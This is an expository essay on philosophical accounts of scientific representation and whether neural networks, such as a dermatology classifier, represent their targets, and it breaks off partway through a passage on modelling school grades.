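# How Neural Networks Represent Real-World Phenomena: Accounts from the Philosophy of Science

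## Scientific models, their targets and neural networks

Scientific representation is the relation between a scientific model and its target, the part of the world that the model is about. A set of equations can represent the Earth's climate, and a carved piece of wood can represent a ship's hull. A model usually covers only some aspects of its target. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of Newton's theory of gravity, which represents the positions and velocities of the planets but not their changes of colour. Scientists study a model and then apply what they find to its target, a step philosophers call surrogative inference.

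An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. Scientists use networks much as they use other models, to predict or classify things in the world, but nobody decides beforehand what each parameter will represent. It is therefore unclear whether a network represents anything and, if it does, whether its parts do too.

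The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) lists conditions that any account of representation has to meet, three of which matter especially for neural networks. First, a model has to allow surrogative inference, which means drawing conclusions about the target by studying the model. Second, a model must be able to be wrong about its target and still be a model of it. Third, representation has a direction, so a photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing without the wing representing the photograph.

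### Schelling's checkerboard

A small model makes the accounts easier to compare. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) drew a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and placed 138 counters of two kinds at random on its 208 squares. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it. If fewer than half of them are of its own kind, the counter moves to the nearest vacant square where at least half would be. Each move can leave other counters with too few neighbours of their own kind, and these then move too. The game ends when the rule requires no more moves.

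At the start, 43 counters did not satisfy this rule, and on average about half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind (53 percent for one kind and 46 percent for the other). In one final arrangement, these shares were about five-sixths and four-fifths, although the rule required only half. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the pattern their combined choices produce. Pancs and Vriend (2003) later showed that segregation appears even if every individual strictly prefers perfect integration.

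Schelling's ultimate concern was segregation by colour in the United States, but he noted that his analysis could apply to any twofold distinction, such as boys and girls or officers and enlisted men. He left out organized discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and allowed that individual choice might matter less than either as a social concern. In his notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), Cosma Shalizi praises the model as beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how American segregation actually arose. Schelling's board of counters therefore fits many targets equally well and may be badly wrong about the one he cared about, which raises the question of what makes it a model of American cities at all.

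### Shared structure and similarity

According to one family of accounts, a model represents its target because the two share a structure. In mathematical logic, a structure is a pair S = ⟨U, R⟩, where U is a set of objects and R is a collection of relations among them. Only the number of objects and which relations hold between which objects matter, not what the objects are.

Three houses, a, b and c, stand in that order from west to east on a street, and three squares, 1, 2 and 3, run from left to right on the board. Pairing a with 1, b with 2 and c with 3 matches each house with exactly one square and each square with exactly one house. It also preserves order, since one house is no farther east than another exactly when its square is no farther right than the other's square. Such a pairing is an *isomorphism*. Pairing a with 2 and b with 1 would not give an isomorphism, because a is no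 farther east than b but square 2 is farther right than square 1.

A *homomorphism* is a less strict mapping, in which relations in one structure must carry over to the other, but several objects in the first may map to the same object in the second. For example, a coarser board might have only two squares, with houses a and b on the left square and house c on the right. Every relation among the houses still holds among their squares, but you can't tell from the board whether a or b is farther west.

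Patrick Suppes held that "model" means the same thing in the empirical sciences as in mathematics, a structure of this kind. For the mapping between model and target, Bas van Fraassen favoured isomorphic embeddings, in which one structure matches part of another, while Newton da Costa and Steven French favoured partial isomorphisms, which can leave undefined whether some relations hold. On this view, the squares in Schelling's model correspond to dwellings, counters to households, and adjacency on the board to adjacency in the street. Surrogative inference is then easy to explain, because the mapping converts a truth about the board into a claim about the city.

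Ronald Giere and Michael Weisberg appeal to similarity instead. For Giere, a scientist hypothesizes that the model resembles the target in certain respects and to a certain degree. Weisberg makes this more exact by weighting features and comparing the ones the model and target share with the ones they do not. The checkerboard and a city both have two groups whose local moves produce clusters, but the board has no rents, banks or laws. Whether the board is similar enough depends on which of these features the user cares about.

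Suárez (2003) argued in *Scientific Representation* that neither similarity nor isomorphism can be what makes one thing represent another. *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* summarizes his case as five arguments, the simplest of which concerns direction. If a checkerboard model is isomorphic to a city, then the city is isomorphic to the board, and each is isomorphic to itself. But the city does not represent the board, and the board does not represent itself. Similarity, on most accounts of it, has the same problem. Homomorphism does somewhat better because it need not run both ways, but everything is still homomorphic to itself.

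The argument from misrepresentation is a stronger objection to the idea that a model represents its target by matching its structure. Physicists now regard J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as wrong, but it was still a model of the atom. If representation required matching structure, a model that failed to match would not represent its target at all, even inaccurately. Shalizi's complaint about Schelling would then make no sense, since Schelling's board would have no target to misrepresent.

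Suárez also argued that neither relation is sufficient for representation. Three siblings in order of age have the same structure as the three houses, but they do not represent the street. In Hilary Putnam's example, an ant leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill, but the ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn a picture of him. Suárez held that neither relation is necessary either, and he argued from variety that scientists represent things by many means, of which these are only two.

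There is a further difficulty on the side of the target. A city is made of bricks and people, and a mapping between structures needs a structure at both ends. Suppes's solution was to let the model correspond to a data model, which for a city might be a cleaned-up census table. Those who look for the structure in the city itself find too many. Suárez, in *Scientific Representation*, a survey article of 2010 that shares its main title with the earlier paper, uses the Forth Rail Bridge near Edinburgh as an example. Count the beams as objects and the bridge has one structure. Count the points where beams meet and it has another, with more elements, so the two are not isomorphic. Which structure the bridge "has" depends on how someone describes it. (An old objection by the mathematician Max Newman, from 1928, presses a related point against purely structural accounts.)

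These arguments refute the bare claim that representation *is* isomorphism or similarity. Few people ever defended the isomorphism version, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its attribution to the structuralists an extrapolation. Later versions add a person who proposes the mapping for some purpose. The proposal determines which thing represents the other, and because a proposal can be false, it also allows for misrepresentation. But then it is mainly the person's act that makes the board a model of the city, and the mapping becomes a standard for judging the model's accuracy. Suárez himself accepts that similarity and isomorphism are common means of representing things. A close match between two structures is also still useful evidence, though it does not by itself establish what represents what.

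### Denotation and an interpretation key

If representation depends on a person's act, that act alone might be enough. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argue that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if somebody stipulates that it does. They may be right, but nobody learns anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker. Stipulation gives *denotation*, the relation by which a name or a model stands for a particular thing, without supporting surrogative inference, in which people learn about the target by reasoning about the model.

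R. I. G. Hughes described modelling as three activities. The model denotes its target, the user demonstrates a result within the model, and the user interprets that result in terms of the target. In Schelling's case, the demonstration is playing the game to the end. Hughes did not claim that these activities define representation, and he said little about how interpretation works.

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen call their account of scientific representation DEKI, after denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. They define a model as a pair M = ⟨X, I⟩, where X is an object and I is an interpretation. In Schelling's model, the object is a paper board with coins on it. The interpretation pairs coins with households and squares with dwellings, which makes the board what Frigg and Nguyen would call a city-representation. The board doesn't have to represent a particular city, just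 as a model of a bridge that nobody builds is still a model of a bridge. Interpretations can also involve quantities. The economist Bill Phillips and his colleague Walter Newlyn built a machine of pipes and tanks to model an economy, with a rule that fixed how much money a litre of water stood for.

The model then represents a target when four conditions hold:

- **D**, denotation. The board stands for some target, say Chicago in 1970.
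- **E**, exemplification. An object exemplifies a property when it has the property and also refers to it. A paint manufacturer's sample card exemplifies its colour but not its rectangular shape. The board, under its interpretation, exemplifies the fact that a demand for half like neighbours ends in neighbourhoods that are four-fifths alike. It does not exemplify having 208 squares.
- **K**, the key. The key is a rule that takes the exemplified properties and returns the properties to be claimed of the target. On a map of the London Underground, the key takes colours to train lines. For the checkerboard a cautious key would take "always ends in clusters" to "is prone to end in clusters".
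- **I**, imputation. The user ascribes at least one of the properties that the key returns to the target. Chicago, on this claim, is prone to segregation even if its residents have only mild preferences.

If the claim about Chicago is false, the board misrepresents Chicago. Shalizi's criticism now makes sense as a criticism of what people impute to American cities based on the board.

DEKI allows both *elementwise* and *holistic* representation. In elementwise representation, which Gabriele Contessa's rival account requires, the user takes every relevant object in the model to denote exactly one object in the target, and does the same for properties and relations. In holistic representation, the user keys up and imputes a property of the model as a whole, so the model's parts need not stand for parts of the target. A network whose inner workings nobody understands could perhaps represent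 holistically even if it could not represent elementwise.

Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, argue that DEKI does better than both resemblance and inferential accounts, although they are judging their own proposal. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that DEKI cannot distinguish justified surrogative inferences from unjustified ones. Their objection has some force, because the definition requires a key but does not specify what makes a key good. The risk of relying on a bad key is small with Schelling's board, because the interpretation is plain and anyone can check what the key does. The risk grows when the model has millions of parts and the key is itself the product of a complicated search.

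### Representation as a licence to infer

Suárez thinks philosophers should stop looking for a deeper relation behind representation. He proposes two necessary conditions for A to represent B, without claiming that they are sufficient. The "representational force" of A must point towards B, and A must allow competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about B. This force is A's capacity to lead such people to think of B, and it depends on how people use A. For example, the force of a spiral staircase may point towards DNA in one setting and towards a spring in another.

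The condition on inference rules out arbitrary signs. In Suárez's example, a sheet of paper represents the sea and two pens represent ships. By moving the pens, one can infer that the ships' courses may cross and that the ships may collide. It is just as easy to stipulate that the pens represent the sea and the paper represents the ships, but then one can no longer infer that the ships may collide. The inferences that a model allows need not have true conclusions, so the account allows for misrepresentation.

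Contessa objected that this leaves unexplained where the inferences come from. Suárez can reply without contradiction that he never meant to explain it, but that won't help someone decide whether to trust a particular inference. Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord try to do better without bringing back denotation or structural mapping. On their account, a model represents a target if and only if it yields scientifically justified answers to questions about the target. For an answer from Schelling's board to be justified, someone must have good reason to treat the counters as households, and measurements must supply the values, such as how many like neighbours people actually demand. The conclusion must also follow from the game and answer a relevant question about the city, and nothing else known about the city may undermine it. By that standard, whether the board represents Chicago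 would depend on evidence that Schelling's abstract study did not set out to provide.

### A network in brief

A simple network consists of layers of units, or neurons. The input layer holds the numbers that describe one case, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number from the layer before by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function g to the sum. In slightly different symbols, Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes the step for a whole layer as

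a⁽ˡ⁾ = g(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Here a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the list of outputs from the previous layer, W⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of weights between the two layers, and a⁽ˡ⁾ is the new list of outputs, or *activations*. Most networks also add a constant to each sum. A common choice for g replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network repeats this step until it reaches the output layer, which may hold a single number or one score for each possible answer.

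Suppose the previous layer's outputs are 1 and 2, and the next layer has two units. The first unit has weights 0.5 and −1, which gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and, after g, 0. The second unit has weights 1 and 1, which gives 3. The layer's activations are therefore (0, 3), which form a point in a plane. For a layer of a thousand units, the point lies in a space of a thousand dimensions. This space is the layer's *activation space*, and every input to the network corresponds to one point in it. An *internal variable* is any quantity computed on the way from input to output, such as the activation of one neuron or the position of the point along a direction that combines many neurons.

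The weights come from training. In the standard case there is a set of examples with known answers. A *loss function* L turns the difference between the network's output and the right answer into a number, and training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

R(f̂) = E[L(f̂(X), Y)]

In this formula, f̂ is the function that the network computes, X is an input, Y is the correct answer, and E is the average over the examples that might occur. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with each weight. The computer then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. The loss depends only on outputs and answers, so it doesn't reward an internal variable for corresponding to anything in the world unless that improves the output.

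A linear regression makes a useful contrast. Suppose a city planner wants to predict y, the percentage of like neighbours in a district, from the average rent x₁ and the share of vacant homes x₂. The planner fits

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where ε is the error that remains. Every coefficient has a meaning that the planner can put into words. β₁ is the change in the predicted percentage when rent rises by one unit and vacancies stay the same. (It need not be the effect of raising rents, since a regression on its own does not separate causes from correlations.) Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, points out that this clarity does not depend on size. A regression with thousands of terms is too big to take in at a glance, but each term keeps its stated role. In a network, what one weight contributes depends on a great many other weights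 and on the non-linear steps between them, and modellers never assumed a link between that weight and some feature of the target.

Researchers have two basic tools for studying what happens between a network's input and output. One is the *probe*, a simple function, often linear, trained to read a chosen property off a layer's activations. For example, to look for rent inside a network that predicts segregation from satellite photographs, a researcher would record a layer's activations for many districts with known rents, fit a regression from activations to rent, and test it on districts left out of the fit. If the probe predicts rent well, the layer contains information about rent that a simple function can extract, but the rest of the network may not use it.

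Researchers address that further question with an *intervention*. They change an internal variable during a run, let the later layers compute as usual and observe the effect on the output. In the small example above, suppose the output is twice the first activation plus the second. The output for (0, 3) is then 3. Setting the second activation to 0 changes the output to 0, so the output depends on that activation. In activation patching, a common form of intervention, researchers copy activations from the run on one input into the run on another. To combine probing with intervention, they move the activations along the direction that a probe associates with rent and check whether the prediction changes as a change in rent should change it.

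### Two meanings of "representation"

AI researchers call a layer's activations "representations" as a matter of course. Duede distinguishes two things that the word can mean. In the *relational* sense, a model represents a target, as the checkerboard represents a city. This is the sense that the accounts above try to explain, and most of them give a role to the people who use the model. In the *functional* sense, which is also at home in neuroscience, a representation is an internal state that does a job in a system, affecting what the system does or helping it to complete a task. (The labels vary. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, gives the name "functional" to theories that emphasize cognitive activity, in contrast to those that emphasize objective relations such as similarity. These belong with Duede's relational sense.)

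Duede thinks the relational question is easy to answer for the network as a whole. Users take the numbers in the input and output layers to denote states of a particular target, such as someone's height and weight, so the network represents that target. The question is harder for the layers in between, because Duede thinks nothing so far justifies a general belief that their units and weights stand for individual aspects of the target. This makes networks similar to highly idealized models, and comparing them with toy models is one way to defend them.

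Duede shows how easily people move from one sense to the other. A network in materials science predicted the formation enthalpy of compounds, the heat taken up or given off when a compound forms from its elements. Its developers found that activations in the first layer grouped the elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers related more to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential domain knowledge. Duede objects that patterns in the activations show how the network processes its inputs, and that we need a further argument to show that they stand for mechanisms in the material.

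Representation does not pass along chains, as Suárez also insists, so even if each layer represents the layer before it, it does not follow that the last hidden layer represents the world. Duede's example is a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph represents the painting rather than the orchard, although information about the orchard may well survive in it. A successful probe likewise shows only that information has survived. Duede's general scepticism is harder to maintain where somebody has found a particular internal variable by probing and then shown by intervention that the output depends on it in the expected way. That would be good evidence of a representation in the functional sense, but such evidence has to be gathered case by case.

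Kieval accepts that probes and interventions can show that a network uses information about meaningful features of the target, but he denies that this gives scientists a representation of the target. In his view, the network itself uses what its layers encode. Scientists who apply a standard network to a new problem draw a conclusion from its output without dividing the network into parts and interpreting them as standing for features of the target. He therefore denies that such networks represent their targets on accounts based on similarity, structure or denotation. He thinks inferential accounts could treat them as representations, but at the risk of making surrogative inference trivial, since any calculation that yields a prediction might then count.

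Kieval and Duede disagree about how much interpretation a model needs. Duede thinks it is enough that the inputs and outputs denote, while Kieval wants an established practice of reasoning from the model's structure to the target. DEKI is closer to Duede's view, because it can work with a key for the model's overall behaviour. But Kieval's objection does show what remains to be done after probing. Even if an internal variable tracks rent and the output depends on it, someone still has to adopt a key that translates facts about that variable into claims about rents in the city, and have some reason to trust that key.

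## Whether a skin-cancer classifier represents skin cancer

Much of the argument over whether neural networks represent their targets concerns a program that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) reported in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* that a single network matched trained specialists. Its users intend it to represent skin cancer, and it classifies images fairly well, but nothing inside it much resembles a disease.

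### The classifier

The team collected 129,450 images of skin, including 3,374 taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument for examining skin lesions. Dermatologists arranged 2,032 diseases in a tree whose three main branches were benign, malignant and non-neoplastic lesions, and an algorithm divided the tree into 757 training classes. Dermatologists also labelled the images from open online collections, but biopsies did not necessarily confirm those labels.

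The network was a Google design called Inception v3, which had already learned to sort 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The team replaced its final layer and retrained all its layers on images of skin. They resized every image to 299 by 299 pixels, the size Inception v3 takes. Each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue, so an input is a list of 268,203 numbers. During training, the team rotated, cropped and flipped the images at random.

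The network's output is a probability for each of the 757 classes. To get the probability of melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, the team added up the probabilities of all the classes under melanoma in the tree:

P(melanoma) = Σ P(c), summed over every class c of melanoma

For the main tests, the team used only images with a biopsy result. One set contained 65 keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, and 70 benign growths that resemble them. Another contained 33 melanomas and 97 nevi, or moles. A third set contained dermatoscope images of 71 melanomas and 40 benign lesions. Between 21 and 25 dermatologists reviewed each set and decided, for each image, whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient.

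The network outputs a probability P, so the team counted a lesion as malignant when P reached a threshold t. *Sensitivity* is the share of malignant lesions that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of benign lesions that it does not flag. Suppose that at some threshold the network flags 30 of the 33 melanomas and 20 of the 97 moles. Its sensitivity would be 30/33, or about 91 percent, and its specificity 77/97, or about 79 percent. Lowering t catches more melanomas but also flags more benign moles. Plotting sensitivity against specificity as t moves from 0 to 1 gives a curve. The area under it was above 0.91 in all three tests, where 1 would be perfect. Most of the dermatologists performed worse than the network's curve.

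The comparison used only images. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged that a dermatologist's impression in the clinic depends on more than how one lesion looks, and they called for tests in real clinics. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* objected that nobody could reproduce or validate the result because the team had not released its images.

By 2026 the classifier is a historical case, and many groups have built similar systems since. *Deep Learning Techniques for the Dermoscopic Differential Diagnosis* (Tognetti, Miracapillo and colleagues, 2024) found encouraging results overall but uneven methods, reporting and clinical validation. As of mid-2025, few public image collections recorded the stage or thickness of each melanoma, which makes it hard to say how well such systems catch the disease early.

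### Unlike its target, and perhaps empty

In 2022 the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech used this classifier as an example of how a network can fail to represent its target. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, reports their argument in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023). The data, a small square of red, green and blue values, is unlike the photograph it came from, and even less like a mole on someone's arm. If a model represents by being similar to its target, as Giere and Weisberg hold, then each step of processing makes the network a poorer representation of skin cancer. Sullivan generalizes the worry into the hypothesis that opaque networks fail to help us understand the world because they are not similar to their targets and therefore do not represent them. She wants to reject this hypothesis.

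Florian Boge's charge concerns the parameters inside the network, and changing the input would not answer it. He compares a network with an equation for a damped oscillation:

d²X/dt² + γ dX/dt + ω²X = 0

If X is the position of a weight on a spring, then γ reflects friction and ω the frequency of the swing. The same equation can describe the changing concentration of a chemical, in which case every symbol has a different meaning. A tiny network might output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Those inputs could stand for two statements or for two diodes in a circuit, and the meaning of the output changes accordingly, but the network's weights have no particular meaning in either case. Boge concludes that the meaning of a trained network comes entirely from how people conceptualize its inputs and outputs.

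One of Boge's referees objected that single units in image networks often respond to recognizable things, such as edges or hues, so a network might develop a model of its own. Boge replied that a model is a device that conscious agents use. He thinks the supposed inner model does not really exist unless scientists construct it themselves, and that talk of it is a metaphor for how a network might suggest new models to them. This reply is harder to accept than his point about the weights, because it depends on a view of models that others need not share.

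Boge also separates two ways a network can be opaque. People may not know *how* it changes in response to data during training, or *what* it has learned afterward. A record of every adjustment to the weights would help with the first problem, but a dermatologist could still have no idea which features of a mole raised the score.

### Networks as toy models

Sullivan replies that philosophers have already dealt with models that look nothing like their targets. A toy model is extremely simple and highly idealized, but its users still take it to refer to something real. Her main example is Schelling's checkerboard, which models real cities even though it leaves out nearly everything about them.

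She admits that networks are not simple, but claims that they function like toy models because scientists use them to refer to real phenomena and because they contain idealizations at every stage. Choosing an architecture can introduce one, since a fully connected network, on her account, treats its input variables as causally independent even when a modeller knows that they affect each other. Resizing the photographs is another idealization, and so is using the finished network on patients unlike those in the training set.

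Sullivan adopts an account of representation from James Nguyen, who co-developed DEKI, instead of one based on similarity. On Nguyen's account, a model represents its target when an interpretation key turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. His example is a photograph of Barack Obama and a copy with its colours inverted. If each colour value v runs from 0 to 255, inversion replaces it with 255 − v, so a brown pixel of (120, 80, 60) becomes a pale blue one of (135, 175, 195). The inverted picture resembles Obama less, but anyone who uses the inversion rule as a key can draw the same conclusions about his face from it as from the original. Sullivan thinks a key can undo the processing of a skin photograph in the same way, for example with one function that reverses the resizing and another that turns the array of numbers back into a picture.

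This works better for the array than for the resizing. Inverting a photograph twice returns the original, so nothing is lost, but shrinking it discards detail that no key can restore. In Esteva's study, the network took images of 299 by 299 pixels, while the dermatologists needed larger ones to see clearly. The shrunken picture therefore does not support all the inferences that the original does. It may still support the ones that matter, and the network's test results are good evidence that it keeps enough information about malignancy. Sullivan's basic point holds, because what counts is which inferences remain possible, and an image can look less like a mole without losing any of them.

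The key for the network itself has two stages. The first translates the weights into features that people can understand. This requires an interpretability method, such as a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output, or a probe combined with an intervention. A researcher might find that differences in pigment across a lesion contributed heavily to a classification of melanoma.

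The second stage goes from those features to the disease. Sullivan models it on the cautious key for Schelling's board, which turns a certainty in the game into a susceptibility in the city. In the network, a particular pattern of pigment leads to a verdict of melanoma for one mole, and the key turns this into the weaker, more general claim that such pigment differences may indicate melanoma. On this view, the individual weights don't have to stand for anything, provided that somebody can interpret higher-level facts about the network. Sullivan can therefore accept most of what Boge says about parameters and still hold that the network represents skin cancer.

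Sullivan also offers a fallback for readers who will not give up similarity. They can leave representation aside and adopt her *idealization failure hypothesis*, which holds that an opaque network fails to provide understanding when its idealizations fail. Philosophers disagree about what makes an idealization succeed. Michael Strevens holds that it should distort only factors that make no difference to the phenomenon. Sullivan acknowledges that she does not give a full account of how idealizations fail in networks, but she suggests that tests for spurious correlations would help detect such failures.

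### Ink on the skin

Surgeons sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion, and the ink can appear in photographs. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that a model for separating moles from melanomas misclassified several benign moles as melanomas when there were markings on the skin nearby, and its specificity fell significantly. In the earlier illustration, 77 of 97 moles were below the threshold. If ink pushed 20 of those above it, specificity would drop from 79 to 59 percent while sensitivity stayed the same, and more healthy people would be sent for a biopsy.

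The likely reason is that doctors mark lesions selectively. The same article notes a theoretical risk that doctors will more often outline the lesions that look more suspicious. If this happens in a training set, ink predicts melanoma well, and training rewards a network for using it.

The first stage of Sullivan's two-stage key might work well here, since a good interpretability method would report that ink near the lesion raised the score. The second stage then yields no true claim about skin, because ink does not make anyone susceptible to melanoma. The ink indicates at most that a doctor was suspicious. A user who applies the key anyway makes a false claim. Under DEKI, the network would still represent skin cancer, but wrongly, just as Schelling's board can misrepresent Chicago. Sullivan's version ties representation to *true* inferences, so it is less clear that she can describe the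 case as misrepresentation. DEKI seems the better choice on this point, since it is natural to say that the classifier is wrong about moles.

Sullivan discusses a similar case in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, her reply to Tamir and Shech. A network predicted the risk of death from pneumonia with high accuracy, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did well because hospitals already had treatment plans for them, so a doctor who used the score to plan treatment could have withheld the care that kept them alive. Sullivan concludes that the network had found a real empirical link but did not represent the target of interest. A skin-cancer classifier that relies on ink could be described in much the same way.

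The fallback hypothesis handles the example more easily. Shrinking the image was a distortion that seems to have done little harm. Treating ink as a sign of disease distorts what makes a difference to whether a mole is malignant, so by Strevens's standard it is a failure. But the hypothesis did not help anyone to find the problem. For that, somebody had to think of ink and then compare moles with and without it, and the next network may have picked up on something that nobody has thought of. (The experiment concerned a different network from Esteva's, whose images were not available for others to check.)

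### What the hidden layers justify

The whole first stage of the key depends on being able to read features off a network. Esteva and colleagues published a figure that seems to show this is possible. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar points near each other, to plot the last hidden layer's 2,048 activations for each of 932 test images in two dimensions. Melanomas clustered in the middle and moles on the right, and benign growths lay opposite the carcinomas that resemble them. The team described this as the network's internal representation of four disease classes.

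Duede offers a way to interpret such a picture without reading too much into it. He places models on a scale from fine-grained, where a user can say what most of a model's parts mean in terms of the target, to highly idealized, where the user can't. His example of a highly idealized model is the lattice gas, in which points move about a grid in discrete steps yet reproduce large-scale patterns in the flow of fluids. A lattice gas has a real target, but its grid does not match the structure of water. Duede puts networks at the idealized end because users can confidently interpret only their inputs and outputs.

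By this standard, Esteva's clusters are weak evidence. The output layer computes the diagnosis from the last hidden layer in a single step, so a network that classifies well must separate the classes there. The clusters therefore follow more or less from the accuracy the team had already measured. They don't show that any of the 2,048 activations stands for an irregular border or an uneven colour.

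Duede also rejects two general arguments for a richer reading. The first is that the network must build complex concepts out of simple ones, since each layer combines the outputs of the one before. He replies that combining functions is not the same as combining meanings, and that the argument assumes the simple parts had meanings to begin with. The second is that contents are *distributed*, with every unit involved in every content. Duede thinks this makes a richer reading harder to defend. Retraining the network, or adding a single example, would change what each unit contributes to every content, so there is no reason to expect any unit to carry a settled meaning. He may overstate this, because a pattern across many units could survive retraining even when the role of each unit does not.

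Saliency maps do not reliably solve the problem. Duede imagines a map for a photograph of an eagle that highlights the beak and the eyes. The map shows only where changes to the pixels would affect the answer, which does not establish that the network identifies eagles by their beaks. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart add that a map describes the network's behaviour close to one image, and that the map for another image that looks nearly the same may be quite different. They also cite tests in which researchers scrambled a network's learned weights or its training labels. Some widely used saliency methods produced similar maps afterwards, so those maps were not showing what the network had learned.

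The first stage is still possible. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) reports that researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford combined generative AI with human expertise to find out which medically relevant factors drive melanoma classifiers' predictions and where the classifiers go wrong. Such work can support specific claims about individual networks, which is compatible with Duede's scepticism about networks in general.

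### Evidence outside the model

Before she wrote about representation, Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the inside of a network matters less than people suppose. She held that our understanding of a phenomenon is limited by *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target. When Schelling published his model of segregation, nobody had shown that people's preferences about neighbours cause actual segregation. The model could explain how segregation might arise (a "how-possibly" explanation), but not why any real city was segregated. Later studies supplied some limited evidence of the link, without any change to the model itself.

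Sullivan supports this by arguing that the hidden workings of a black-box network are often irrelevant, so long as its users know its high-level task and have evidence linking it to the phenomenon. Similarly, a climate scientist whose simulation calculates factorials (such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) does not need to know which of several methods the computer uses, and it does not matter whether someone plays Schelling's game on a computer or on a Go board.

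Räz and Beisbart deny that the cases are alike. A short rule gives the factorial of any whole number, but nobody has a rule for telling which images show melanoma. People have correct answers only for the training and test images and very few others. The function that the network computes is available, in a sense, but it is too complicated for anyone to predict its output for a slightly different image. Schelling's rules, by contrast, are simple and he chose them himself, so a person can reason about their effects.

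Räz and Beisbart also ask what kind of understanding a network gives. They quote Sullivan's suggestion that a melanoma model could help physicians understand why certain interventions are relevant, and could discover new visual patterns for others to investigate. They accept that networks can prompt research in this way, but consider this a weak kind of understanding. Understanding why something happens requires something close to the actual explanation, which accurate prediction does not provide. A network can be accurate for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia case shows.

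Their strongest point is that link uncertainty cannot be separated from ignorance of the model. To learn whether a classifier is properly linked to melanoma, someone has to learn what it responds to, which is a fact about the classifier. The ink case partly supports them, since finding the fault meant learning something about the model. But the fault could be found by comparing outputs, without examining the network's internals, and Sullivan recommends this sort of external check. Her view seems to require only some knowledge of how a network behaves, which is much less than knowing what its weights do.

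Tamir and Shech suggest a more modest target. As Sullivan quotes them, a network helps us understand the relationships among features in the data, and we should not expect it to explain why a feature is predictive. On this proposal, a classifier that relies on ink may represent its target quite accurately, because ink and melanoma do occur together in its photographs. Sullivan objects that scientists use such relationships to learn about the world.

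The toy-model analogy has also come under attack from another direction. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates the part that networks play in explanation and so leads people to expect too much of them. Jensen prefers to compare them with *phenomenological models*, which capture a regularity without saying what produces it. A standard example, which Boge also discusses, is Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths λ of light that hydrogen gives off:

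1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here R is a constant, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers with n₂ larger than n₁. The formula fits the observed lines very well, but an explanation of them came only with Bohr's model of the atom. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) makes a related comparison and concludes that building such networks is mostly indifferent to theories of the subject matter. Esteva's network fits this conclusion only partly, because dermatologists drew up the tree of diseases, and training on its fine divisions worked better than training on a few broad ones.

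The classifier is more like Rydberg's formula than Schelling's board. Esteva's team had plenty of evidence that their network's scores correlated with biopsy results but proposed no mechanism, whereas Schelling proposed a mechanism with little evidence that it operated in cities. Jensen therefore replaces link uncertainty with *mechanism uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what causes the dependencies a network has discovered. The dependency between ink and cancer may well have been real, but an explanation of how it arose was missing. Someone who knows that doctors ink the moles that worry them can predict that ink will mislead the classifier wherever doctors also mark harmless moles. Testing the network on more photographs from the same clinics would not have revealed this, however many it classified correctly.

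## Learning about school grades without interpreting the network's parts

Nobody can say what a single weight in the skin-cancer classifier means, and Sullivan's defence of such networks as toy models still requires someone to translate the weights into features that people understand. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) accept that the weights stand for nothing in particular, but argue that scientists can skip this translation and still learn about the target from the function that the network computes as a whole.

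### Grades at two Portuguese schools

As an example, Freiesleben and colleagues ask how students' language skills relate to their mathematical skills, using grades as a rough measure of both. Their data come from Cortez and Silva, who combined school reports and questionnaires from two public schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal in 2005 and 2006. There are 395 records for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese. Grades run from 0 to 20, and each record has about thirty other entries, such as the parents' education, weekly study time and number of absences.

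The simplest model is a regression with one input:

maths grade = 0.80 + 0.77 × Portuguese grade + ε

A student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, has an expected maths grade of 10.46. The expected maths grade is 0.77 points higher for each additional point in Portuguese, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a model *elementwise* if every variable represents a component of the target, every relation represents a dependency between components, and every parameter represents a property of such a dependency, such as its strength. The regression meets this definition except for ε, which is a placeholder for everything about maths grades that the Portuguese grade doesn't account for. An element's meaning can depend on the rest of the model. For example, what a coefficient means depends on which other inputs the regression includes.

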